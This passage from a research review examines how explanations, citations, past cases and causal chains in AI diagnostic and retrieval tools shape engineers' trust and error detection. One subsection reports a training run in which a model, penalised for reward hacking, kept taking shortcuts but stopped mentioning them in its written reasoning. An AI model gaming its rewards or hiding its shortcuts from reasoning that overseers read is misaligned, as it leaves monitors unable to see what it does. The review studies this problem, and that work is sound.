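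This evidence is modest because Amazu and colleagues ran about 30 tests on these two groups, and the group with filtering set its controls less accurately during the flood. Still, it is consistent with Kleinberg and Marsh's finding that a large causal diagram helped only when the relevant links stood out. Moving the procedures from paper to the screen made little difference to how the scenarios ended. Operators seem to benefit more from seeing less information at busy moments than from seeing the same information in a new format.

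However, filtering alarms is safer than filtering causes, because engineers can decide in advance which alarms matter most in a given plant. An archive tool that shows only one causal chain uses a similarity score to exclude the others.

### Inspecting requirements with ChatGPT

Language models can also help quality engineers check documents. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering*, Broccia, Arora and colleagues (2026) studied the inspection of software requirements, the statements of what a program must do. Inspectors look for "smells", signs of a possible problem such as a vague pronoun or two contradictory requirements. They must also judge whether a smell is harmless or could lead developers to build the wrong thing.

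In the experiment, 34 undergraduates in computer engineering inspected the requirements for two simple video games, one with ChatGPT and the other without. Half the students used ChatGPT in the first session and half in the second, a week later. Each document had about 40 requirements, about half of which contained a smell. The researchers measured detection with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed smells and false alarms.

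Students scored about 8% higher without ChatGPT, but the uncertainty ranges for the two conditions overlapped, so the phrase "evidence of the negative effect" in the paper's subtitle is a little strong. ChatGPT made no detectable difference to how long the inspection took or how well students judged which of the smells they had found were harmful.

The experiment had no fixed explanation to test, so the result doesn't show that explanations did harm. Students received definitions and examples of each smell and a short lesson that included advice on writing prompts. They then asked ChatGPT whatever they liked, about as many requirements as they chose. Some may have asked for reasons and others only for a verdict, and the researchers did not compare the two. Broccia and colleagues suggest that students left part of the reading to ChatGPT, which is plausible but untested.

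Factory workers with a heatmap received one prediction about one board and could check the marked area in a moment. Students using ChatGPT could get a fluent paragraph about a requirement but still have to reread the whole document to find out whether that requirement contradicted another. Users of an open-ended chat tool have to work out for themselves what evidence would count against an answer.

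The experiment also raises a concern about training. Students generally did better in the second session, but the researchers estimate that those who started without ChatGPT improved by about 12% on average, compared with about 7% for those who started with it. The design can't cleanly separate learning from the effect of the tool, because the students who started with ChatGPT had to work without it later. If the difference in learning is real, new quality staff may need to diagnose some failures unaided before they use a tool that suggests causes.

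These participants were students, and the researchers warn that experienced inspectors might respond differently. Professionals seem to like explanations of this kind. In another study that Broccia and colleagues review, industry experts rated a language model's explanations of ambiguous requirements at 3.84 out of 5 on average for qualities such as usefulness and relevance, but nobody measured whether the explanations helped them find more ambiguities.

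## Experiments on showing sources and similar past cases

A retrieval tool can show an old pump report next to its suggestion instead of writing an explanation. The engineer may trust the suggestion more just because the tool cited a report, without opening it. But an engineer who reads the report may learn that the old pump had loose bolts, look up the torque on the new one and reject the suggestion. A research review, *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), similarly distinguishes cues that make an answer easier to verify from cues that make it look more authoritative.

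### Trust without opening the source

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions on any subject and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. The answers came with no citations, one or five. Some participants saw citations to websites that matched the answer, while others saw citations drawn at random from other people's questions. Citations raised trust, and one citation raised it as much as five. Random citations also raised trust, but less than relevant ones. ChatGPT wrote each answer before a web search found pages to cite, so the citations played no part in producing the answer.

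Participants could hover over a citation to see its web address. When people checked random citations this way, they gave the answers an average rating of 7.55, no better than the 7.73 for answers without citations. Seeing the address may have been enough to remove the benefit, but people who already doubted an answer may also have been more likely to check its citations.

In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) ran a much larger experiment, with 4,927 people in the United States. One group read Google's AI answers to nine questions, and another read the same answers with reference links. The links raised trust by only 0.09 points on a seven-point scale. Replacing one link with a bad one made no detectable difference.

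Most of the bad links were broken, and the estimate for broken links is precise enough to rule out a loss of trust as large as the gain from having links. Only two questions had a working link to an irrelevant page, so irrelevant links could still reduce trust by that much. An archive tool is more likely to give an irrelevant source than a broken link, by citing a real report about a leak with a different cause.

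Neither experiment recorded whether people accepted more wrong answers.

### Accepting right and wrong answers

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) did measure acceptance in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 people eight yes-or-no questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. A fictional language model answered every question and was right half the time. Some answers came with a paragraph of supporting detail, some with three links, some with both and some with neither. The links led to real, relevant pages that were mostly accurate.

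| What people saw | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | -11.0 points |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | -4.6 points |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.2 points |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3.0 points |

The first gap is negative because Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people get wrong, so the wrong answers sounded more plausible. Explanations increased agreement with right and wrong answers alike. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.002). When people had both explanations and sources, they accepted wrong answers almost as often as when they had neither.

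Sources also made people more confident, whether or not the model was right. When the model gave a wrong answer without an explanation, average confidence was 5.43 out of 7 with sources and 4.92 without them. Sources helped people spot wrong answers somewhat better, but also made them more confident in decisions that were still mostly wrong.

People opened at least one link for 26% of the answers that had them, and 189 of the 308 participants never opened any. When the model was wrong, people who opened a link gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't open them and 19.5% for those without links. By these figures, the roughly one-quarter of cases in which people opened a link account for slightly more than half of the improvement on wrong answers. Opening links was optional, so the people who did may already have been more careful. It's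 unclear why links would help people who didn't open them, and that part of the improvement may be chance.

Among those who opened a link, 63% still accepted the wrong answer, although the pages tended to contain the right information, such as Brazil's population. An old failure report is a less helpful source, because a report on the old pump can't show whether the bolts on the new pump are loose.

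### How often people look

Outside experiments, people open sources far less often. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages That Produce an AI Overview* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed the web browsing of 900 US adults throughout March 2025. People clicked on a source cited in Google's AI summary in about 1% of visits to pages with a summary. They ended their browsing session after 26% of those visits, compared with 16% of visits to pages without a summary. Many of these searches were probably trivial, and an engineer with a leaking pump has more reason to open the sources.

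People asked to check an answer don't necessarily open its sources either. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots, without mentioning the references. The students rarely looked at the references, but their satisfaction with the answers was mostly above 4 out of 5.

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) got a very different result by putting the evidence on the same page as the AI's answer. The 208 participants saw eight claims, each with an AI verdict of true or false and two documents they could open with a click. They had up to five minutes to decide whether to use the verdict or "do more research". All but three participants opened at least one document.

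| Study | Task | How often people looked at sources |
|---|---|---|
| Chapekis and colleagues | Everyday Google searches | Clicked on a cited source in about 1% of visits |
| Ding and colleagues | Own questions to a chatbot | Hovered over a citation for 9.8% of answers |
| Ouyang and Narechania | Evaluating chatbot answers | Hovered over or clicked on fewer than 25% of references, whichever the chatbot |
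| Kim and colleagues | Difficult yes-or-no questions | Opened a link for 26% of answers |
| Warren and colleagues | Checking claims, with documents on the page | 64% of people opened both documents for every claim |

The tasks differ too much for the table to show that placement alone caused the difference. Still, a company can easily put the old report on the same screen as the suggestion, and Warren and colleagues' results give some reason to try. In their pilot sessions, where people had to judge the claim itself and had no time limit, they often read the documents so closely that they ignored the AI, so the researchers changed the task to draw attention back to the AI.

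In the main experiment, people used 73.4% of the AI's correct verdicts and 35.7% of its incorrect ones. This gap is much wider than the one Kim and colleagues found, but everyone had access to the documents, so the experiment could not measure how much the documents contributed. Participants could also choose "do more research" without doing any, which probably made it easier to turn down the AI's verdicts.

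People seem to read written explanations in place of some of the documents. Of those who saw only the verdict and the AI's stated certainty, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% to 57% of those who also had a written explanation, depending on its type. The explanations had no detectable effect on how often people used right or wrong verdicts. Kim and colleagues saw a smaller drop in clicks when they added an explanation, and that drop could be due to chance. If an archive tool writes a fluent summary of an old case, some engineers will read it instead of the report, even though the coolant is usually listed in the report rather than the summary.

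A tool can also make the report quicker to read by showing only the relevant passages. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI-generated answers that contained known errors against a reference document. Some had the full document, some the passages a keyword search had found in it, and some a language model's explanation of whether the document supported the answer. People with the passages worked faster than those with the full document, and their judgements were of comparable quality. People with the explanation were also fast, but they relied on it too much and were less accurate. For the pump, this favours showing the two sentences about torque from the 8D report rather than the whole report or a generated explanation of its relevance.

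People can read a source and still judge it by appearances. Warren and colleagues had removed the publishers' names from the documents, and some participants tried to infer reliability from the style or took statistics as a sign of quality. An old 8D report with a precise torque reading may look well investigated even if the team never tested whether low torque caused the leak.

### What a past case adds

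The idea of explaining advice with a similar case came from an earlier generation of AI. *A Systematic Review and Taxonomy of Explanations* (Nunes and Jannach, 2020) reports that expert systems usually explained their advice by listing the rules they had applied, which non-experts often found hard to understand. Case-based reasoning solves a new problem by retrieving a similar old one and adapting its solution, so the old case can also serve as the explanation.

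In 2003, Cunningham, Doyle and Loughrey compared explanations by similar case with explanations by rule in a system that predicted blood-alcohol levels. People found the similar cases more convincing, but a convincing explanation can also lead people to accept a wrong prediction. Such tests were uncommon. Nunes and Jannach classed only 22 of the 217 papers they selected as evaluations, and 190 as proposing a technique or describing a tool.

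Later experiments measured decisions, and the results for examples were unimpressive, both in Haag's pooled estimate and in the experiment by Casolin and colleagues. A past failure could be more useful than the examples in those experiments because it comes with conditions that an engineer can compare. A citation to a maintenance manual supports a general statement, such as that low torque can let a gasket relax. A good 8D report also gives the pump model, the operating hours, the coolant, the torque reading and the test that confirmed the cause. Suppose the archive also contains a leak from a swollen gasket at another plant. The engineer could then compare three pumps, with invented details:

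| Condition | Pump on the bench | Old leak from low torque | Old leak from a swollen gasket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symptom | Leak at housing joint | Leak at housing joint | Leak at housing joint |
| Pump model | A | A | B |
| Operating hours | 900 | 850 | 2,400 |
| Bolt torque | Normal | Low | Normal |
| Coolant | New type | Old type | New type |

Each old case matches the new one on three of the five conditions, so counting matches doesn't favour either cause. The low-torque case matches on symptom, model and hours, which are weak evidence of what went wrong. The other case matches on symptom too, but also on torque and coolant, the two conditions that distinguish the causes. A search that compares wording could still rank the low-torque case first because of its surface similarity.

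If the tool shows only the low-torque case, the engineer can still notice that the torque doesn't match, but the screen doesn't show that the same symptom has had another cause. The case also isn't independent support for the suggestion, because the suggestion came from it.

A single case also doesn't show how often each cause has occurred. Suppose the archive contains 12 leaks at this joint, of which seven came from low torque, three from swollen gaskets and two from scratched flanges. One matching report makes low torque look like the established cause, although it explains only seven of the 12. If the logged torque was low in all seven of those cases and normal in the other five, a normal reading on the new pump leaves five comparable cases. Three of those involved swollen gaskets, so the engineer has a reason to inspect the gasket first. The counts depend on the accuracy of the old diagnoses,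 but even rough counts would show the engineer that the leak could have a different cause from the one in the best match.

### Showing differences and rival cases

Designers of case-based systems recognised this danger early. *Enhancing Academic Advisement with Case-Based Reasoning* (Tonguthaisri, 2003), a thesis on software for advising students, lists presenting exceptions as a design guideline for avoiding biased reasoning. Some recent experiments come close to testing the idea, but they compare claims with evidence, not new failures with old ones.

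*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested a display that marks where a claim does not match its evidence. Ninety people who worked with data rated ten statements about visitors to an online shop, four of which were wrong. One of the wrong statements gave the share of traffic from email for customers aged 45 to 70, but the calculation had included all ages. One group saw only the statements, and another also saw the code behind them. A third group saw a panel with the steps of the calculation, and when a statement was wrong, both the statement and the mismatch appeared in red.

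On a scale from -3 (very inaccurate) to 3 (very accurate), people who saw no evidence rated the wrong statements 1.63 on average. The average was 0.03 with the code and -2.17 with the panel. The panel also raised ratings of correct statements from 1.11 to 2.79. People told right from wrong much better with the panel, but they may have just followed the colour. The red marks were always correct, so participants had no reason to doubt them. An archive tool would first have to detect that the coolants differ and that the difference matters.

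The code is in some ways the more informative comparison, because it had no red marks and still made people much more sceptical of wrong statements. People who saw the panel gave the chatbot lower reliability ratings than people who saw the code (0.77 against 1.80 on the same kind of scale). A company that chooses a tool by user ratings could therefore reject the one that makes its mistakes easiest to see.

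Warren and colleagues tried describing agreement and conflict in words, with less success. One version of their written explanation listed parts of the documents that agreed or conflicted with the claim and so affected the AI's certainty, while another only argued for the verdict. People who saw the list used fewer of the wrong verdicts than people who saw the argument (32.1% against 39.5%), but also fewer of the right ones (71.4% against 76.1%). Neither difference was distinguishable from chance. Everyone had access to the documents, so the explanations may have added little.

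The content of the lists may have been part of the problem. For a claim that windmills never produce as much energy as it takes to build them, the list included a useful item, a contradiction in one document, but also an unhelpful note that "expended to" matched "invested in building". Some participants found such explanations contradictory and confusing. An archive tool that listed every difference between two pump reports would have the same fault, since the reports may differ in dozens of ways, including the technician's name.

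Causal chains could help here by showing which differences matter. Showing the chains for low torque and a swollen gasket alongside the old cases would direct the engineer to torque and coolant, the two rows of the table that distinguish these two causes.

People can still overlook a conflict that is in plain view. Three of the explanations that Kim and colleagues showed for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and South America's at about 430 million. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it didn't. The contradictions arose by accident in only three questions, which may have differed in other ways, but the high rate of agreement is still worrying. A tool that shows "torque: normal"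 beside "torque: low" may need to highlight the conflict.

Seeing rival answers together may also help. Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, asked people to choose the more trustworthy of two RAG answers, one of which was objectively better. People chose the better answer more often when they had explanations of where the information came from, how well facts supported the answer or how much of the topic it covered. The clarity of the answers and people's existing beliefs also influenced their choices, so users could still choose a well-written report of the wrong cause over a terse report of the right one.

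Users may mistake a careful comparison for proof. *VArify* (2026), which describes a tool for checking language-model answers in food science, cites a study in which even experts on knowledge graphs (networks of linked facts) could trust wrong answers too much when the answers came with helpful-looking visualisations. An engineer who carefully compares two old cases side by side could similarly assume that the new pump must have the same cause as one of them, low torque or a swollen gasket, and miss a scratched flange.

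## Technical tests of whether the displayed reasons are true

In most of the experiments on people, the researchers knew which sources and explanations were correct, but an engineer using an archive tool does not. The search may return a case with a different cause, the language model may cite a report that played no part in its answer, and the causal chain in that report may be incomplete or wrong. Researchers can test for all of these faults without users, usually by changing a tool's input and checking how its output changes.

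### Similar reports with different causes

A toy example with five yes-or-no features shows where similarity scores go wrong. Each report gets a 1 for every feature it mentions and a 0 for the rest. The new report mentions a pump, coolant and a leak, but no mechanism, because nobody has found one yet. The archive contains reports of the old pump leak, caused by low torque, and a fuel valve leak, caused by a swollen seal.

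| Report | Pump | Coolant | Leak | Low torque | Swelling | Cosine similarity to the new report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New pump leak | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | |
| Old pump leak from low torque | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.87 |
| Old fuel-valve leak from swelling | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.41 |

The torque case shares three features with the new report, so its similarity is 3/(√3 × √4) = 0.87. The fuel-valve case shares one, which gives 1/(√3 × √2) = 0.41. The torque case ranks first by a wide margin, but it is the wrong match, since it was the fuel valve that failed in the same way as the new pump. Doubling the weight of the two mechanism columns wouldn't help, because the new report has a zero in both.

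Suppose the engineer then inspects the gasket, finds the swelling and searches again. The new report becomes (1,1,1,0,1), and the scores become 0.75 for the torque case and 0.71 for the fuel valve. The torque case, which is the wrong one, still ranks first because it matches on the pump and the coolant as well as the leak. Doubling the weight of the mechanism columns now reverses the order, with 0.43 for the torque case and 0.85 for the fuel valve. This suggests that a tool should offer a second search, weighted towards mechanism, once the engineer has a finding about the mechanism to enter.

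Real embeddings capture related meanings much better than this and may place "swollen gasket" close to "softened seal", but they can't supply a fact that is missing from the new report.

*An Evaluation Framework for Fault Diagnosis Using Technical Manuals in Retrieval-Augmented LLMs*, by Lukens, Bishof and colleagues, reports a related difficulty. It tested whether software could match an operator's observation to the right fault code, using an operator's manual for army trucks that lists 224 malfunctions. When the software had to choose from the manual's codes, plain retrieval did better than language models. In a chat format, the software struggled to link observations to codes at all. Real operators' descriptions would probably be harder to match, because the test observations were written by a language model that had been given the manual's text.

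Some developers try to build causes into the search. Trilla, Yiboe and colleagues (2024), in *Industrial-Grade Smart Troubleshooting through Causal Technical Language Processing*, describe a proof of concept at the train manufacturer Alstom. They worried that words and repairs can go together for no useful reason. Reports about brakes, for instance, may share both a vocabulary and a set of usual repairs, so a word can predict a repair merely because both are common in brake work. To correct for this, they estimate the probability of a solution *S* for an observed problem *O* by summing over every root cause *C* and every subsystem *Z*:

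P(*S* | do(*O*)) = Σ P(*C* | *Z*) × P(*S* | *C*, *Z*, *O*) × P(*Z*)

The term "do(*O*)" means that the formula treats the problem as set by an experimenter rather than observed. This removes the subsystem's influence on which problems appear.

Trilla and colleagues report that the system classified root causes correctly more than 80% of the time on average, using several collections of 4,000 to 20,000 records. But they apply the correction only to solutions. They rank root causes by the ordinary probability P(*C* | *O*), so the ranking still reflects which causes have tended to accompany which wording. The 20 root-cause categories are also very broad. In the worked example, a brake fault on a tram, the system gave a 90% probability to "part physically damaged", a category that doesn't give an engineer much to check. The most probable of the 302 solution categories got less than 6%.

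### Citations that did not produce the answer

Even when the search finds the right report, the language model may not use it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, distinguish a correct citation, where the document supports the statement, from a faithful one, where the document also helped produce it. A model that learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany can give that answer first and then cite any document that supports it, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalisation. The reader sees the same screen as if the model had used the document.

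Researchers tested whether Command R+, a large model that Cohere built to answer with citations, would cite passages that didn't support its answers. The model first answered questions from Wikipedia passages. The researchers then copied a few words from each answer into a passage that didn't support it and ran the question again. The model cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when it came from a random document, and in 57% when it was relevant but hadn't been cited the first time.

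The 57% is probably a poor guide to how common the problem is. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a much smaller open model, with better controls. They counted every answer, whereas Wallat and colleagues had counted only those that repeated the copied words. The model followed the copied words for 9% to 15% of its claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 3% on a set based on web pages. Differences between the models may explain some of the gap between the studies.

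In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker in a Batman film and cited the article about him. Khan and Bhuyan then added four words from that answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the article on Ledger was still available.

Khan and Bhuyan also show that a test of this kind can easily mislead. In one variant, they added the words to passages that the model had already cited for a different statement. The model had cited all of these passages before the change and cited them 79% to 90% of the time afterwards, so the high rate alone does not show that the added words caused the citations. Wallat and colleagues had reported 55% for a similar variant without comparing it with the rate before the change.

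Rewarding a model for correct answers doesn't seem to make its citations more faithful. Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents that other groups had trained this way from the same base model, and found no detectable improvement in any of them. Their test could have missed an improvement of less than about seven percentage points.

These tests show that citations can follow surface wording, but they don't show where the answer came from. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested the answer's source more directly by changing a fact, usually a date, everywhere it appeared in the retrieved passages. The model had used the passages if it gave the changed fact, and had relied on its training if it gave the original.

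Across six open models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the answers the researchers could classify came from training rather than from the sources. Within one family of models, the rate rose with size, from 1.2% for the smallest to 13.3% for the largest. It also depended on how far the researchers moved the date. For one mid-sized model, it was 4.6% for shifts of two to five years and 16.3% for shifts of more than a century, so no single figure describes how often a model ignores its sources.

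In the four larger models, answers from training included a citation 89% to 100% of the time, about as often as answers from the passages. Software that checks whether a cited passage supports a claim distinguished the two kinds of answer no better than chance. In one model, the checker gave higher average support scores to the answers from training, although none of the passages cited for them contained the date in the answer.

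Searching the passages for the date would have exposed those answers, but only because the researchers had removed it. In normal use, an answer from training will often agree with the retrieved record. When it does, comparing the two cannot show whether the answer came from training or from the record.

An explanation that doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer is often still useful to an engineer. Fok and Weld argue that such an explanation can help with a single decision if it can be checked. If the tool cites an old report for a torque limit and the report does give that limit, the engineer can use it, however the model arrived at the number. The citation does more harm when the engineer treats it as the reason for a diagnosis. A language model may suggest low torque because loose bolts are a common cause of leaks everywhere, then cite the one old report that mentions them. The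 suggestion then appears to come from the plant's own experience, although it came from a general rule of thumb.

A model's training can also override a plant's records, for example when the plant has adopted an unusual torque limit. The largest model that Abbas, Zia and Windridge tested from the first family handled such conflicts well in about a quarter of its cases, giving both the altered date and the date from its training, with a warning that the source seemed wrong. In a quality tool, such a warning would give the engineer a reason to look up the limit.

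All these tests used general-knowledge questions and fairly small or old models. Companies may now use far stronger models, and private failure records contain fewer facts that a model could have learned in training. Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, traced the citation process inside one of the small models and found that it relied heavily on shallow cues, such as matching names. It is unknown whether the strongest current models do the same. But a company can run the substitution test on its own tool by changing the cause in a copy of the old pump report from low torque to a scratched flange and checking whether the suggestion changes too.

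### Written reasoning that omits the shortcut

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a tool could show this text as its system rationale. Google has described how training can make such text less informative. In a small training run that was not part of any production model, the model was penalized for "reward hacking", which means finding a way to score well without properly doing the task. The penalty accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well.

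Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the results in a passage quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Over the run, words associated with such shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, so the penalty is the likely cause. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, present the episode as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

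This was one small run on tasks unrelated to diagnosis, but a company could create similar pressure by accident. If engineers rate each rationale and the developers train the tool on those ratings, a rationale such as "these two reports use similar words" will probably score badly and an explanation of how gaskets relax will score well. The tool may learn to write about gaskets while still choosing cases by their wording. Its ratings would improve, and nobody could tell from the rationales that it still chose cases this way.

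A tool that ranks cases by similarity can simply print the similarity score and the matching terms, instead of asking a language model why the tool chose a case. This rationale is dull, but it accurately reflects the basis for the ranking and doesn't look like a diagnosis.

### Short chains and uncertain links

A tool that displays a causal chain also depends on what people wrote down. An FMEA table lists as many failures as possible, so it tends to be broad but shallow. In an example from Bahr and colleagues, inadequate heating leads to a cold solder joint, which leads to an intermittent connection, and the countermeasure is to raise the temperature. The entry doesn't explain why the heating was inadequate, so an engineer can't tell whether to inspect the heater, its settings or the temperature sensor. Some entries are even less helpful. In the battery-production table that Bahr and colleagues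 used, the measure "Wait for work instruction" is linked to 17 different causes.

Fujiu, Okazaki and colleagues (2025), in *FBS Model-based Maintenance Record Accumulation for Failure-Cause Inference in Manufacturing Systems*, say this emphasis on coverage is to blame. They cite Toyota's "five whys" method, which implies that a root cause usually lies at least five steps back from the failure. They also cite an earlier study in which causes inferred from FMEA tables were less detailed than the ones experts listed. Maintenance records often go deeper, but technicians write them in their own words and rarely explain how the machine works.

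Their remedy is to build a model of the production line before any failures occur, then attach each failure to the place where it happened. The model covers function (what something is for), behaviour (what it does) and structure (what it consists of). For the leaking pump, the function might be to keep coolant inside the housing, the behaviour would be the gasket pressing evenly against both faces, and the structure would include the gasket, bolts and flange. A technician who records a leak then has a place to enter the uneven pressure and the loose bolts that caused it. The model also includes the gasket and flange, which reminds the technician that they can fail too.

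Fujiu and colleagues tested a RAG system on a training line that assembles LEGO cars. They stored 168 maintenance records as 1,176 linked items. They asked the system for the causes of two failures, with and without a model of the line, and compared its answers with lists from two experts. The model of the line made little difference for a misaligned assembly, where the archive had many records in similar words. For a roof that had shifted in the robot's grip, the archive had few relevant records and they used different wording. The system found five of the experts' eight causes for this failure with the model of the line and three without it.

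This is encouraging, but two failures are very few. The comparison also doesn't show that longer chains help, because both versions of the archive kept the same links between causes and effects. They differed in whether the records were attached to the model of the line, and in how the software divided the records for searching. Even with the model in place, some searches about assembly wrongly returned failures from the press that fixes the roof on, apparently because both steps involve positioning the pallet and the robot.

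Longer chains are also more likely to contain an error, because every link can be wrong. If a worn torque wrench led to the low torque, the chain for the old pump leak has four links, from the wrench to low torque, to uneven clamping, to a relaxed gasket and to the leak. If each link is right 90% of the time and errors are independent, the whole chain is right 0.9⁴ = 66% of the time, and a six-link chain is right 53% of the time. For 90% of four-link chains to be entirely right, each link would have to be right 97.4% of the time.

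Errors in real records are unlikely to be independent. One careless investigation may get several links wrong at once, and this clustering leaves more chains entirely right than if errors were independent. If an engineer's measurements confirm two of the four links, the chance that the whole chain is right rises to 81% under the same assumptions. This favours displays that show the evidence for each link separately, since one confidence score for the whole chain doesn't show which link to check first. These figures concern only whether the chain is true of the old pump, not whether it applies to the new one.

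### Searching a graph of failures

Bahr and colleagues address the retrieval problem by turning the FMEA table into a knowledge graph that links failures, effects, causes, countermeasures and process steps. When a user asks a question, a language model translates it into a database query. If the query finds nothing, the tool runs a similarity search of the graph instead.

To test it, they wrote questions with known answers and measured how much of the necessary information each system retrieved (recall) and how well it ranked relevant information (precision).

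| System | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG on the table | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Knowledge graph, similarity search only | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| Knowledge graph, database query first | 0.46 | 0.82 |

Most of the gain came from the database queries. One question was how many failure effects had a severity above 5. The query counted all 14, while ordinary RAG, which received only three retrieved passages, answered three. Queries work very well for counting and ranking, but deciding whether an old cause applies to a new leak is a different kind of problem. The tool's recall was also 0.46, so it failed to retrieve more than half of the information it needed.

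When the tool falls back on similarity search, it shows the cosine distance between the question and the retrieved text, which Bahr and colleagues present as a signal of uncertainty. A large distance is a good reason for doubt, but a small one can falsely reassure the engineer, as in the toy example, where the wrong case was by far the closer match.

Bahr and colleagues also had ten people, some of them FMEA experts, look up information with both the chatbot and the original Excel spreadsheet. Participants rated the chatbot's usability at 4.71 out of 5 and the spreadsheet's at 2.10. They rated the chatbot slightly higher for correctness (4.71 against 4.38) and took an average of 1 minute 19 seconds per task with it, compared with 1 minute 51 seconds with the spreadsheet. Experts said seeing the retrieved context helped them trust the answers.

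The study shows that people would rather ask a chatbot than search a large spreadsheet. But the participants judged correctness themselves, everyone who used the chatbot could see the context, and no task required rejecting a wrong suggestion. The study therefore can't show whether the extra trust was deserved.

### Checking causes before they reach the engineer

Raj (2026), in *Plant Memory*, describes a system with more checks on whether the recorded causes are true. It extracts the component, symptom, failure mode, root cause and repair from maintenance work orders. It stores each of these as a separate fact, with the exact words it came from, a confidence score between 0 and 1, and a status of proposed, verified or rejected. Technicians review the facts, starting with the least certain. The system shows the supporting work orders with every answer.

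The system ranks the causes of a recurring failure by adding up the evidence for each. A verified cause in a past work order counts as 1, a proposed cause counts as its confidence, and a rejected one counts as 0. A technician's general statement about the machine adds 2.0 if verified and 1.2 if not. If fewer than three past failures of that machine have a known cause, the system adds cases from similar machines at half weight. It also marks any answer based on fewer than three cases as having sparse evidence.

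Suppose the archive has four proposed cases of low torque, each with a confidence of 0.75, and two verified cases of swelling. Low torque scores 4 × 0.75 = 3.0 and swelling scores 2.0, so the system gives low torque 60% of the total and labels it "high". If a technician adds a statement that this pump's gaskets tend to swell, and someone verifies it, swelling ranks first with 4.0 out of 7.0, or 57%.

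These percentages describe the plant's history. The ranking is based on the machine and the type of failure, but not the torque reading on the pump that is leaking today. After a change of coolant, low torque could keep its "high" label for months while every new leak came from swelling. Showing the work orders partly remedies this, because an engineer who opens them can see that all the low-torque cases predate the change.

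A "verified" reason can also be wrong, because a reviewer can confirm that a technician wrote "low torque" without anyone having established that low torque caused the leak. The problem appeared in Raj's test, which used 400 simulated work orders from a rice mill and asked 28 questions about the most common cause of a repeated failure. Plant Memory's first answer was right for 82.1% of the questions, compared with 53.6% for taking the most frequent entry in the root-cause column. In three of its five errors, the system answered "normal wear" when the true cause was poor lubrication or moisture. In two of those three, the most common entry in the original records was "life over", so the system had accurately reproduced a wrong diagnosis.

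As Raj acknowledges, the simulation favors the system because the same project produced both the artificial records and the vocabulary for reading them. Two of its results are still useful for designers. The system identified a root cause for only 62% of the failures, but every cause it identified was correct because it left the field empty when the record contained no evidence. It then prompts technicians about unexplained failures that keep recurring. When the simulation introduced gearbox leaks from a blocked breather, a problem missing from the system's vocabulary, the system flagged all seven cases for an engineer to review. This is similar to the swollen gasket case, where the most useful response is to point out that something is new.

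Raj also tested a language model for extracting the facts. It identified the failure mode correctly in 55.4% of cases, compared with 88.9% for hand-written rules, partly because it relied on misleading "preventive" labels. The test used only one model, with little time to reason, so a stronger one might well outperform the rules. In the final design, the language model fills some gaps, and when its output differs from that of the rules, the fact moves up the review queue.

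*Evidence-Driven Reasoning for Industrial Maintenance Using Heterogeneous Data* (O'Donncha, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system, Condition Insight, which IBM researchers evaluated on about 1,500 machines and other assets at 14 operating sites. Ordinary software first summarises the work orders and meter readings and matches them to known failure mechanisms from FMEA data. A language model then writes an explanation limited to these results and classes the asset as "Normal", "Needs Attention" or "Not Enough Data". A separate set of fixed rules also classes the asset, so that the software can detect disagreements. A substantial share of assets were classed as "Not Enough Data", which is reassuring because a language model can write an explanation even when the data are insufficient.

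The model's classification agreed with the rules 91% of the time when its instructions spelled them out, up from 70% with a general request for a summary. Another language model, acting as judge, found that fewer than 1% of the first model's statements lacked support in the evidence. A supported statement can still be the wrong diagnosis, as the old pump report shows. Restricting explanations to known mechanisms is also risky if the FMEA table has gaps. If the table omits swelling as a way for this gasket to fail, the tool may attribute the leak to a listed mechanism instead.

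Giving the model more evidence does not always improve its explanations. Porbeck, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity*, had language models explain 12 software bugs using 93 combinations of evidence. The program code and the failing test improved the explanations most, while large amounts of general material tended to make them vague. When a model then tried to fix the bugs, good explanations were associated with more successful repairs, and the worst explanations were sometimes associated with fewer successful repairs than having no explanation. The explanations may not have caused these differences, because harder bugs may lead to both bad explanations and failed repairs. For a quality tool, the results still favour giving the model this pump's torque log rather than the whole maintenance manual.

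None of the developers of these industrial systems measured whether engineers accept the suggestions that apply and reject the ones that don't.

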